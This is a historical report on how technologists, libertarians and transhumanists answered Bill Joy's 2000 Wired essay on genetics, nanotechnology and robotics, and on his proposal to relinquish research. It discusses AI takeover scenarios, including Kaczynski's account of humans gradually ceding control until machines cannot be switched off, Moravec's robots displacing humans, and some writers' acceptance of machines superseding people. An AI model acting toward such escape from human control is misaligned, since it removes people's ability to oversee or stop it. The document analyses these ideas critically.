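# How technology optimists answered Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

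## Joy's warning and the people it was addressed to, 1998 to March 2000

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, was the cover story of *Wired* magazine's April 2000 issue. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might end the human species, perhaps within two generations, and that scientists should give up some lines of research to prevent this. Many readers thanked him. The best-known replies came from Joy's peers in and around the technology industry, who expected these technologies to do a great deal of good. They included the philosopher Max More, the research director John Seely Brown, the writers Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Freeman Dyson. This report calls them technology optimists, although not all of them dismissed Joy's warning. Some thought the dangers were imaginary, while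 Kurzweil and others thought they were real but objected to giving up the research.

Joy's credentials made him hard to dismiss. He was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose machines ran much of the early Web. Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay for the *New York Times*, wrote that Joy had developed an early version of Unix as a graduate student at Berkeley and had worked at Sun on the Java programming language and on Jini, a system for linking hundreds of thousands of appliances over the Internet. He had also been co-chairman of a presidential commission on the future of information technology. Since 1989 he had lived in Aspen, Colorado, where he ran a small research laboratory for Sun.

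### A hotel bar at Lake Tahoe

In the autumn of 1998 Joy and Kurzweil both spoke at a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder at Lake Tahoe. Afterwards Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who worked on consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on stage. Kurzweil, who had built a reading machine for the blind, held that technical progress was speeding up and that people would merge with robots or turn into them. Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such ideas before and taken them for science fiction, but it bothered him that an engineer with Kurzweil's record was now presenting them as a near-term possibility.

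Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, recalled expecting his exchange with Searle to be the more controversial part of the evening. By then, nanotechnology researchers were chiding him for the conversation in the bar that had prompted Joy's warning.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy stopped at a passage about a world in which machines do everything better than people can. In this argument, either people let the machines make their own decisions or a few people keep control of them. If the machines decide, people accept one machine decision after another because the results are better, until society is so complicated that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This could happen without anyone handing over power on purpose or the machines seizing it. If a small elite keeps control, it no longer needs anyone else's labour.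 A ruthless elite might kill off the rest of humanity, while a kind one would look after people's health and find them hobbies. Those people might be happy, but they would have about as much freedom as domestic animals.

Joy learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over seventeen years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". The account of drift holds up best, because it needs no hostile machine or conspiracy. But the whole passage depends on its opening assumption that machines will outdo people at everything, which Kaczynski did not argue for.

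Joy turned for reasons to believe the supposition to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Moravec compared robots to the placental mammals of North America, which crossed into South America when the isthmus of Panama rose and displaced nearly all the marsupials there within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and would bid up prices until humans could no longer afford to live, again without anyone intending it. Moravec allowed that real markets are not completely free and that governments could tax and regulate the robot industries for some time, but he expected robots to succeed humans in the end and was fairly cheerful about it. Joy took his worry to his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who told him that the changes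 would come gradually and people would get used to them.

### From self-replication to extinction

Joy grouped his three technologies under the initials GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He counted machine intelligence as part of robotics. Thinking machines are only one of the three dangers, though it is easy to remember the essay as a warning about them because it opens with Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec. An engineered plague or a runaway nanomachine could kill on the scale Joy feared without being intelligent.

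All three involve self-replication, the ability of an organism, a machine or a program to copy itself. Joy explained the point most plainly later in 2000, to Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*. A bomb made in a factory is gone once somebody sets it off, but a flu virus takes over part of the body of whoever catches it and makes more virus, so the harm can grow far beyond the first act until the spread reaches some limit. If every copy makes one more copy per cycle, one replicator becomes 2ⁿ after *n* cycles, or about a trillion after forty. Joy added that replicators that mutate can also become resistant to whatever people use against them. He compared recalling them to eradicating all the world's mosquitoes.

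Joy's example from genetics was a "white plague", a disease designed to kill selectively and named after a Frank Herbert novel. He also drew on the energy analysts Amory and Hunter Lovins, whose attack on genetically engineered crops *Wired* printed directly after his essay. They wrote that novel life forms cannot be recalled once they are loose, which is Joy's point about replication applied to soybeans and maize already in the fields.

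Eric Drexler was the leading advocate of nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that could build other machines, including copies of itself. He also warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might outcompete real bacteria, spread like pollen and consume the living world, a scenario known as gray goo. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it. He saw a parallel in robotics, where he thought it would be a small step from the first intelligent robot to a robot species.

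Replication explains why a release could be so bad. Joy's second claim, about access, was meant to show why somebody would release something. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials, protected information and large installations, so in practice only states have managed it. Joy expected GNR to need none of these, because all three fields were turning into branches of computing. Knowledge alone would then be enough to cause mass harm, which he called knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and the problem would lie with rogue individuals and no longer with rogue states. As biologists come to design organisms on a screen, he told Walker, the barrier to entry gets very low "and finally disappears completely". In the same answer he conceded that genetics still depended on laboratory experiments, so in 2000 this part of the case was a forecast. If making a pathogen continues to require skilled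 hands and equipment, knowledge alone is not enough, and the parallel with nuclear weapons is closer than Joy allowed.

Joy was inconsistent about whom to fear. Before the essay came out, he warned of "one crazy person doing something very bad". But he told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond-style megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. The difference affects the remedy because a code of ethics might restrain a careful company but would not stop a madman.

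Joy was also concerned that companies were developing GNR for profit, whereas armed forces had controlled many of the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century and kept them at restricted sites. Each commercial advance looked beneficial on its own. Joy compared this with the Manhattan Project, in which physicists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first, and continued after Germany had surrendered. He thought such a process gains momentum without the people involved noticing. He estimated that technology evolves about a thousand times faster than culture, but did not say how he had measured either.

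Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines that would serve as an immune system for the biosphere and hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body it belongs to. He also thought that nobody could build shields against engineered diseases or robots in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He gave Walker a more general argument. Attackers need to succeed only once, so defenders have to stop every virus, including those nobody has seen before, and a perfect immune system is impossible. This shows that no defence will be perfect, but whether an imperfect one would be enough depends on how much damage a single failure causes, so the argument again depends on self-replication. Joy is right that near-perfection is not good enough if one release can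 spread without limit, but he has not shown that defence must fail if vaccines, quarantine or obstacles in the environment would slow the spread.

He also considered escape into space, which Kurzweil and others had in mind for the long run, but rejected it because colonists would leave most people behind and the danger might well travel with them.

Joy wrote that by 2030 engineers would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Doubling every eighteen months for thirty years gives twenty doublings, or a factor of 1,048,576. Joy had long expected the shrinking of silicon circuits to stall around 2010, but changed his mind when he learned of progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements. That progress also persuaded him that a breakthrough to assemblers, molecular machines that build other machines,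 was likely within twenty years. His expertise supports the forecast about computing power better than the one about assemblers, because a molecular switch is still a long way from an assembler. He was as good a judge of computing power as anyone, but he took from Kurzweil and Moravec the claim that a million-fold increase would be enough for a machine with human intelligence.

Joy cited other people's estimates of the chance of the worst case. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even" chance of coming through, and remarked that people always accused him of optimism. Joy found neither figure encouraging, and noted that both left out horrors short of extinction. Both figures are judgements that aren't based on any record of past cases. Leslie's also covered the next five centuries and every cause of extinction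 he could think of, so it can't be used to estimate how dangerous GNR would be by 2030.

### The remedy and its gaps

With shields and escape ruled out, Joy saw one realistic course, which he called relinquishment. It meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. As Joy explained it, such weapons take enormous effort to create, but once they exist others can copy them easily, and terrorists may acquire them. A country is therefore safer if nobody creates them in the first place. This reasoning fits GNR well and explains why Joy wanted to intervene as early as the research stage. The precedent fits less well in another respect, because Nixon was closing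 a military programme that his own government ran and paid for, whereas GNR belonged to thousands of companies and universities with good peaceful reasons to continue. Joy saw this difficulty and described the task as applying the method to technologies "much more commercial than military".

To check that people complied, Joy wanted a system like the one for biological weapons but far larger, with inspections in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Companies would have to open up proprietary work, perhaps in return for new kinds of intellectual property protection. Scientists and engineers would adopt a strict code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it, even if doing so seriously harmed them. Joy acknowledged that all this would reduce privacy and freedom of action and that many people would resist. He did not mention that the treaty banning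 biological weapons had no inspection system in 2000, when governments were still negotiating one.

Joy did not specify which knowledge should be relinquished beyond "certain kinds", and he gave no list or test for identifying them. A reader cannot tell from the essay whether relinquishment would close a few laboratories or most of molecular biology. He also did not name a body that would make the choice. When Walker asked whether a political movement could restrain the whole sector, Joy said that this would be very rational, but that "we don't really have the mechanisms institutionally" and would have to develop new ones.

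Joy was weaker still on enforcement. Joel Garreau of the *Washington Post*, whose report Atlee (2000) reprinted in *Are we awake yet?*, asked Joy how he personally would stop the progression he feared. Joy said that Sun had always struggled with being an ethical innovator and that its people were tool builders, then added, "I'm trailing off here." He told Markoff that he doubted whether anyone could rein in such development in the commercial world, where, by his own account, nearly all of it was happening. Tom Atlee, who ran a small institute for citizen deliberation and urged his readers to read the essay, wrote that Joy painfully seemed to have no idea what to do. Joy later proposed a five-point programme in the *Washington Post*, but it was not in the essay that people were answering in the spring of 2000. They had to guess what relinquishment would look like in practice, and their guesses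 differed a great deal.

### The circle Joy was writing for

Joy knew many of the people he was addressing, and some of them had been discussing his subject for longer than he had. *Wired* came out of a network around Stewart Brand. Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* follows that network from 1968 to 1998, covering the *Whole Earth Catalog* (a guide to tools and ideas for the counterculture), the WELL (an early online community) and the launch of *Wired* in 1993. According to Turner, Brand and his colleagues brought the hippies' communal ideals to Silicon Valley, where the computer came to stand for a collaborative utopia. Kevin Kelly, who had edited the Whole Earth magazine, became the first executive editor of *Wired*. By 2000 the magazine had changed hands. The libertarian writer Virginia Postrel, in *Joy, to the World*, complained that the publisher Condé Nast had replaced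 its "Bay Area techno-exuberance" with celebrities, and counted Joy's cover story as a celebrity piece. She disliked the essay, so her account of the magazine's decline is not neutral. Still, it was surprising and newsworthy that *Wired* put a long warning against technology on its cover.

Brand's circle was already uneasy about the pace of change. In 1996 he, Hillis and the musician Brian Eno had founded the Long Now Foundation to encourage thinking on a scale of ten thousand years. Its main project was a mechanical clock that Hillis designed to tick once a year, sound once a century and bring out a cuckoo every millennium. In the Long Now Foundation's *The Foundation*, Brand wrote that civilization was working itself into a "pathologically short attention span", and he listed the acceleration of technology first among the possible causes. His diagnosis was close to Joy's, but he and Hillis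 had responded with a clock and a library, without asking anyone to stop doing research.

Drexler and Christine Peterson had started the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Brand advised it, and Joy spoke at its first conference, in October 1989, before about 150 invited guests. Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* gives the title of his talk as "What could we do with a trillion processors?" According to Foresight Institute's *1989*, he admitted that he had trouble imagining the answer. Other speakers discussed the dangers of the technology. Ralph Merkle of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto spoke about controlling self-replicating systems, the political scientist Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology, and the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued for keeping research open and unclassified.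 Joy's fear of replicators was therefore already familiar to the nanotechnologists, who had been working on safeguards for a decade and had mostly concluded that the research should go ahead in the open.

The Extropians, further from the mainstream, were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human lives and capacities well beyond their present limits. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) dates the movement from 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. The two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and many people first met transhumanist ideas on its mailing list. One of More's principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that free exchange produces better arrangements than a government can plan. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist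 James Hughes describes the early movement as radically libertarian and says its members saw the state as a threat to their self-transformation. Joy's remedy seemed to call for the kind of state they most distrusted. They had invited Hans Moravec, whose forecast frightened Joy, to give the keynote at their first conference, in Sunnyvale in 1994.

### March 2000

Garreau's report on the essay appeared on Sunday 12 March, the day before *Wired* reached the newsstands. Markoff's appeared on the Monday, and the essay went online on the Tuesday. Both reporters presented it as dissent from within the industry. Joy told Garreau that he meant the piece to recall Einstein's letter of 1939, which alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Only days earlier, *Fortune* had carried a much more optimistic cover article by Joy, "Digital Wonders". He told Markoff that the *Fortune*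 piece dealt with short-term matters in the computer business and the *Wired* essay with long-term forces that would be harder to control.

The first comments from Joy's peers were as much about him as about his argument. Brand told Garreau that nobody was more phlegmatic than Joy and called him "the adult in the room". Hillis told Markoff that very few technologists step back to look at the whole picture, and that most who do tend toward optimism. Only Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as chief technology officer of Microsoft, raised a substantive objection. He wrote to Markoff that people had predicted catastrophe for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them, and that they usually predict that the next generation of technology will be the really different and scary one. This is a fair warning about the track record of such forecasts, but it does not address Joy's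 reason for thinking GNR different, which was self-replication. Joy had expected this sort of reply. He told Garreau that some people would now feel free to dismiss his warning because the computer failures many had feared at the turn of the millennium had not happened.

The Toronto *Globe and Mail* ran its story on 14 March under the headline *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000). On technologists' mailing lists, people again mentioned Joy's reputation first. In *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, Cisler (2000) recommended the essay to nettime subscribers because of who had written it, and remarked that others had said the same things before. Peter Trei, who worked for the security company RSA, sent the Politech list a message titled *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (2000). He wrote that Joy was no nut and had "reputation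 capital to burn", and asked people to take a serious look.

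## Libertarians and transhumanists: giving up research would need a police state, March 2000 to March 2001

The Extropians, the transhumanists around Max More, were arguing about Joy's essay within hours of its publication. M. E. Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, told their mailing list on 13 March that it was surprisingly thoughtful, and predicted that most people would come to share Joy's wish to prevent the end of humanity. A member replied the same day, in *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), that "the end of humanity" could mean two things. Extropians would oppose a biotechnology accident that killed everybody, or a world turned into gray goo, but they accepted that people might change a great deal over the next century and might even stop being biological. Some agreed with Moravec, who regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and did not mind if they took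 over. The member admitted that many people would think this no better than extinction. Joy came close to thinking so himself, so he and the Extropians partly disagreed about what would count as a catastrophe.

Late that evening John Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, called the essay standard Luddite stuff and said it was sad to see such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. Within an hour and a half the programmer Hal Finney (2000) posted a long criticism, *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* Finney thought that Joy had hardly described the dangers, and that he had relied for his view of robots on Moravec, who was no economist and had overlooked comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain by specialising and trading even if one is worse at everything. (The principle does not show that people would earn enough to pay for land and energy once robots were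 bidding for them, which was Moravec's worry.) The list had debated gray goo at length and concluded that comparable technology could probably defeat it.

Finney took Joy's call for "transparency" to mean universal monitoring. He complained that Joy had not discussed the dangers of setting up such a system, or the poor people who would suffer and die if a halt to technology slowed economic growth. He also thought Joy had considered how much was at stake but neglected how likely the disasters were. Finney said he had made the same mistake about the computer failures expected at the turn of the millennium.

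The economist Robin Hanson (2000), writing in the same discussion, called the essay a sermon. He thought its central intuition was that descendants who chose to become more robotic would no longer be human, and he compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who forgets how strange his own generation would have looked to its ancestors. Ken Clements (2000) was much more pleased with the essay and expected it to be a turning point, because the public would learn from it that molecular nanotechnology was coming.

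The cypherpunks, programmers who promoted strong encryption as a protection against governments, heard about the essay from Peter Trei on 15 March. Trei took Joy's warning seriously, but he called the essay "manna from heaven" for people who wanted to centralise and tighten control, and expected opponents of privacy and anonymity to cite it. When *Wired* printed his comment in July, it left out the part where he took the warning seriously, so he came across as more hostile than he had been. On the Extropians' list, Pruitt (2000), in *The future doesn't need us*, also feared that the essay would become a "marketing slick for the statist crowd".

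People also discussed the essay on a private *Wired* mailing list that included Joy. More (2000), who had not yet read the essay, told the Extropians on 14 March that the writer Charles Platt was criticising the magazine for publishing it, and that Stewart Brand, Howard Rheingold and Paul Saffo had already replied. More did not give Platt's reasons, so it is unclear whether Platt thought the essay badly argued or politically dangerous.

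### Max More's objections

More published his own answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), through the Extropy Institute on 7 May. He respected Joy's courage in making his fears public, but argued that Joy had ignored earlier work, that relinquishment could not work and that it was "ethically appalling". He also objected that relinquishment would in practice bring authoritarian control and still fail, but he left that argument for a separate reply, and the libertarians made it more fully than he did.

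More's complaint that Joy had ignored earlier work was partly fair, though it did not show that Joy was wrong about the danger. More wrote that the Foresight Institute had spent years planning for the dangers of nanotechnology, that the Extropians had been publishing since 1988, and that Joy had not contacted them before alarming a public already afraid of genetic engineering. Joy had passed over safeguards that nanotechnologists had proposed, such as machines that stop working without a rare ingredient. But More went too far in writing that Joy showed no sign of having read any of the people who had devoted themselves to these questions. Joy had discussed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and had taken much of his argument from Kurzweil and Moravec. More was careless himself, writing that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had prompted Joy's concern, when it was one between Kurzweil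 and Searle.

More objected on practical grounds to a sentence of Joy's that began "If we could agree, as a species". Six billion people would not agree, More wrote, because the technologies offered them enormous material and medical benefits as well as weapons. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so they could hardly stop every company and hidden group from working on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Narrower voluntary limits might reduce accidents among developers who observed them, but less careful or less benevolent developers would refuse. More concluded that open societies should speed up their research so that they would have the most advanced knowledge when they needed to defend themselves.

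More's nuclear example is weaker than he made it sound. In 2000, fifty-five years after Hiroshima, eight countries had nuclear weapons. The weapons had spread despite controls, but slowly, and a slow spread helps a good deal if the aim is to gain time. More could have answered with Joy's own point that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics need no rare materials for inspectors to track.

More also declined to discuss genetic engineering, which he considered an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence. Yet it was the only one of the three fields in which people could already make things that copy themselves. He conceded more to Joy on artificial intelligence than his title suggests. He granted that an unfriendly, explosively improving machine intelligence was a real danger that needed continued attention, and he wanted people to develop measures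 against it. He also hoped people could avoid a contest with machines by absorbing the new technology as it arrived, through implants and through their organisations.

More's ethical objection began with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet whatever the evidence, because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. According to More, Joy had biased the choice in a similar way by treating relinquishment as a small sacrifice that would protect against extinction. More thought relinquishment had practically no chance of working and would do great harm, because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that genetics and nanotechnology might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people tolerate only because they are used to it.

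About 55 million people died in 2000, out of a population of six billion. One percentage point of extinction risk is therefore roughly equivalent to 60 million deaths, slightly more than a year's deaths from all causes. If relinquishment lowered the risk by five points, it would be worth a delay of more than five years, even on the extravagant assumption that the forgone technologies would have abolished death as soon as they arrived. This counts only people alive in 2000, and including future generations would strengthen Joy's case much further. So the lives lost by delaying medical advances are not a sufficient argument against relinquishment. More's argument also depends on his claim that relinquishment would not reduce the risk. He expected a partial ban to increase it by disarming responsible people and leaving the technologies to the hateful and the power-hungry.

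He also wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and the drive to surpass human limits. He thought that Joy put safety and caution first, and that they disagreed about basic values as well as facts. Few people outside the movement would have accepted this argument, because the dangers Joy described would fall on everybody, not only on those willing to risk their lives for knowledge.

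### Every garage and every basement

Virginia Postrel, writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason* in June, was as scornful of Joy as anyone, but she agreed with him that the technologies could be frightening and that the danger came from cheap, scattered production followed by self-replication. She objected to controlling them by treaty and inspection. She argued that the desire for weapons would be enough to make people cheat, and so would the hope of escaping poverty or saving a dying relative. China and India would pay for nanotechnology because it promised material plenty, and there would always be rich eccentrics who wanted to live forever. To stop all of them, Postrel wrote, the authorities would need constant surveillance of "every garage, every basement, every bathroom" on the planet, when they could not even find a suspected abortion-clinic bomber in the hills of North Carolina.

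Postrel noticed, as More had, that Joy's policy required people to agree on what they want and where they are going. They do not agree, so by Joy's own reasoning they cannot know what to relinquish. Postrel concluded from this disagreement that a society that cannot foresee every hazard should instead develop as much knowledge as possible, so that it has many ways to recover. The United States had given up biological weapons, but had kept its Centers for Disease Control and went on vaccinating its soldiers. Her argument is a good reply to a ban on whole fields, but a weaker one to a danger that would leave nobody to recover. On that danger Postrel offered only questions, such as whether engineers could make nanomachines depend on an outside source of energy.

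She cited Baghdad as proof that a government can hide banned weapons from inspectors. Iraq did hide a germ-weapons programme for several years after the 1991 Gulf War. But American forces found no stockpiles when they searched the country after the 2003 invasion, so the inspections had achieved more than she supposed.

*Wired* published about ten pages of letters from 85 readers in its July issue. An Extropian who reported on them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) had expected readers to criticise Joy harshly, and was disappointed that most were grateful to him. A minority made the enforcement argument, several in only a few sentences. In Wired's *Rants & Raves*, John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, wrote that outlawing nanotechnology would push it underground, leaving everyone else unprepared when a secret laboratory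 made a breakthrough and used it against them. A worldwide police state might hunt down the researchers, but Gilmore thought it would work about as well as the drug war and destroy the "right to be left alone". He proposed moving faster than the problems arise, as Silicon Valley did. He gave no reason to think that defences against a plague could be developed as fast as software.

Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine, technology and society at UCLA, thought that people would never agree to forgo advanced technology unless a disaster came first. He argued that anyone who seriously wanted to delay it would have to impose an intrusive totalitarian system on the whole world. Stock was also untroubled by the outcome Joy most feared, and wrote that if machines were one day to transcend people, "so be it". The software architect Samantha Atkins had spent her working life trying to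 bring these possibilities about, and promised to fight anyone who tried to stop her. She believed that humanity had a long-term future only if it transformed itself. Her letter offers little argument, but it is evidence that some capable people would refuse to comply.

Jim Clark, the founder of Silicon Graphics and Netscape, doubted that any group of scientists could be large enough to halt a line of research, and thought it better for enlightened people to discover dangerous things first. He still offered to help Joy. The novelist Vernor Vinge suggested a test for proposals like Joy's: a kind of relinquishment is probably bad if enforcing it requires technology that nobody has relinquished. An inspectorate that used advanced robots to stop other people from building them would have a monopoly on such robots.

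Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee who sat on the Foresight Institute's board, argued that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have an advantage at first, but that people could probably contain them once the technology matured. In a column quoted in the Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he said that limits on research might slow the constructive uses and so lengthen this "window of vulnerability". In June, an Extropian's *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000) excerpted an article which claimed that bans on research would need a global police state "even to fail plausibly". The writer cited an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets, after which German missiles fell on London but no British missiles fell on Germany. The example is poor, because the British government remained free to build rockets during the seventy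 years after the law passed.

### The enforcement argument

Few of these writers set out the whole argument, but the pieces fit together:

1. A ban on dangerous research works only if everyone in the world observes it, because one group that carries on could release a replicator.
2. People will not all stop voluntarily, since the same research promises cures, wealth and weapons.
3. GNR needs no large or unusual facilities, so the enforcers would have to watch everybody.
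4. Surveillance on that scale would destroy personal freedom, and some people would still evade it.
5. Those who evaded it would be the least scrupulous, and everyone else would have given up the knowledge needed for defence.

Joy himself had made the claim about facilities, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *May / June 2000 Bulletin* (2000) carried the same reasoning. But if anyone with a computer can make a plague, no inspector can prevent it without watching everyone who has a computer. If making a plague still takes skilled people and special equipment, inspectors have something to look for, but the danger is less widespread than Joy said. The critics' argument also has a problem. It requires the technology to be easy enough for outlaws to develop in secret, and if it is that easy, continuing the research in the open will put it within reach of far more people.

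The claim that a ban must be universal holds for deliberate attacks, because a single determined group is enough to start an epidemic. But Joy was more worried about a business accident, and a partial ban could make one less likely by reducing the number of laboratories doing the work. Suppose that a thousand laboratories each have a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic release each year. The total risk is about one percent a year, and it falls to about a tenth of one percent if nine hundred of them stop. A partial ban would therefore help unless the remaining hundred were about ten times as careless as the average had been, or the world lost defences it needed. More and Reynolds believed it would lose them, but neither tried to estimate how much protection the extra research would provide.

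Joy had already conceded in *Wired* (2000) that surveillance would mean losing some privacy and freedom. He also recognised that checking becomes harder as forbidden work looks more like legitimate work, and that GNR, unlike nuclear technology, does not divide neatly into commercial and military parts. Finney was wrong only in suggesting that Joy had said nothing about the loss of privacy and freedom. Joy had mentioned it in a sentence or two, but had not asked whether it was justified or who would watch the inspectors.

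Joy's critics usually attacked a broader ban than the one he had described. Joy wrote of verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies". Max More took him to mean all of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, along with their associated fields, and Postrel wrote of a total ban. Joy's vagueness was largely to blame, but the amount of surveillance depends on how wide the ban is. Inspectors would have to close hospitals and universities to stop all of molecular biology, but to stop work on a few pathogens they might only have to watch the companies that sell the materials. The historian George Dyson observed in his letter to *Wired* that a few credit cards and accounts with suppliers might soon be enough to create a designer organism. He meant that access was becoming easy, but governments can also check what people buy from suppliers without searching people's homes.

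Gilmore's comparison with the drug war has the same limitation. Dealers evade drug bans because millions of people will pay for drugs. People would probably evade a ban on all genetics or nanotechnology too, because millions would want cures for cancer, but there is very little demand for plagues.

Reynolds and Kopel (2000), in *Wait a Nano-Second…*, turned Joy's own historical example, the abandonment of biological weapons, against him. Drawing on Ed Regis's history *The Biology of Doom*, they wrote that before the treaty of 1972 the American and Soviet programmes had run roughly in parallel, and neither country had given them high priority. Once the Americans had stopped, they argued, the Soviet Union saw a chance of a decisive advantage. It set up a new organisation called Biopreparat, expanded its work on anthrax and tularemia, and accumulated huge stocks of smallpox bred to be more lethal.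 Several smaller countries that had signed the treaty also increased their efforts. Reynolds and Kopel concluded that a ban on nanotechnology would likewise give outlaws an extra reason to develop it.

This badly damages Joy's case, since he had called the episode a "shining example". The United States may still have been right to stop, because it avoided creating weapons for others to copy, but its restraint did not keep the weapons from existing. The Soviet expansion followed the treaty, and the incentive Reynolds and Kopel describe is plausible, but this does not prove that the treaty caused it. Because the treaty had no inspections, their example shows only that a promise without them is not enough, which was Joy's reason for wanting them. It also gives only limited support to the fear of outlaws, because Biopreparat was a large organisation with a superpower's budget, not a hidden cell.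 Reynolds and Kopel added that nobody had used these Cold War stockpiles, and agreed with Regis that politics and culture had restrained governments more than technology had. They took this as a reason to care more about peace and prosperity than about particular machines. Joy could have claimed it as evidence that a shared taboo does some good.

The critics paid less attention to Joy's proposed oath and its duty to blow the whistle. The radiologist Otto Kunst did address it, asking in his letter to *Wired* whether moral rules could keep every member of a profession away from forbidden knowledge. Moral rules could not do that, but an oath might still lead someone to expose a programme that needs many trained people. The West learned much of what it knew about Biopreparat from scientists who had worked there, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, after the programme had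 been running for some fifteen years.

In later years Joy relied more on the oath and less on inspection. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) pointed out that Joy objected to the war on terrorism's effect on civil liberties while apparently asking for something similar in technology. Joy answered that he was not asking the government to do it, because centralised schemes did not work and scientists had to police themselves. Self-policing avoids most of the police-state objection, but it also gives up most of the protection against the "extreme individuals" of his essay, whom no professional body controls. When Reiss asked what would make scientists accept such rules, Joy replied "Catastrophe", which is close to what Stock had written three years earlier.

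Joy also had an answer on liberty that his critics had not considered. He feared that governments would build a police state in the name of protecting people from terrorists, and said that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. The libertarians had compared a world under relinquishment with a free one. If a single engineered epidemic would bring in the same surveillance anyway, they should have compared relinquishment with the world after such an epidemic, and it would have looked less harmful to liberty. But this argument helps Joy only if relinquishment would make the epidemic less likely, which he had not shown.

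Nearly all these writers feared that research would go underground, and so did Kurzweil. In his letter to *Wired*, he warned that abandoning broad areas of technology would leave the expertise with the least responsible practitioners. A ban would certainly give secret groups a larger share of the remaining research. But they would not necessarily make faster progress, because they depend on published papers, commercial instruments and people trained in open laboratories, all of which would become scarcer. A government with its own universities could manage without these, but a small terrorist group probably could not. The argument therefore applies better to hostile states than to the lone fanatics whom Joy had in mind.

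### Gilder and Vigilante

In March 2001 George Gilder, whose Lake Tahoe conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, and Richard Vigilante published another attack on Joy, "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!", in the *American Spectator*. Like the other libertarians, they opposed relinquishment, but they also denied that the dangers he described were possible.

If the weapons were impossible to build, as they argued, there was nothing to ban and no need to argue about surveillance. But they could not then warn that outlaws would build them in secret laboratories. Postrel, More and Reynolds could give that warning because they accepted that at least some of the dangers were real.

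In his reply to Gilder and Vigilante, Kurzweil also opposed giving up broad areas of research, but he defended Joy's claim that the dangers were feasible. His own position depended on that claim, because he wanted to relinquish certain specific designs and develop defences, and neither would be worthwhile if self-replicating technologies could do no great harm.

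## Technologists who doubted the forecast itself, April to December 2000

Several computer scientists questioned Joy's forecast in 2000, earlier and more carefully than Gilder and Vigilante did. They thought Joy and Kurzweil had both made the mistake of projecting the growth of computing power decades ahead without asking whether the remaining science might be much harder or how governments, companies and customers would react. They therefore found Kurzweil's promises as doubtful as Joy's fears, and thought it was too early to give up any research.

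### The Stanford symposium

Joy met some of the doubters on 1 April 2000, at a public symposium at Stanford on the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised it after Kurzweil and Moravec published their books on intelligent machines. Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy, Kevin Kelly, Ralph Merkle and the astronomer Frank Drake spoke, along with John Holland and John Koza, who had pioneered programs that improve by a kind of natural selection. In The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* (2000), a member of the audience put the crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel, and he invited nobody who believed that only a biological brain can think, so the doubts came from people who accepted that machines might one day be intelligent.

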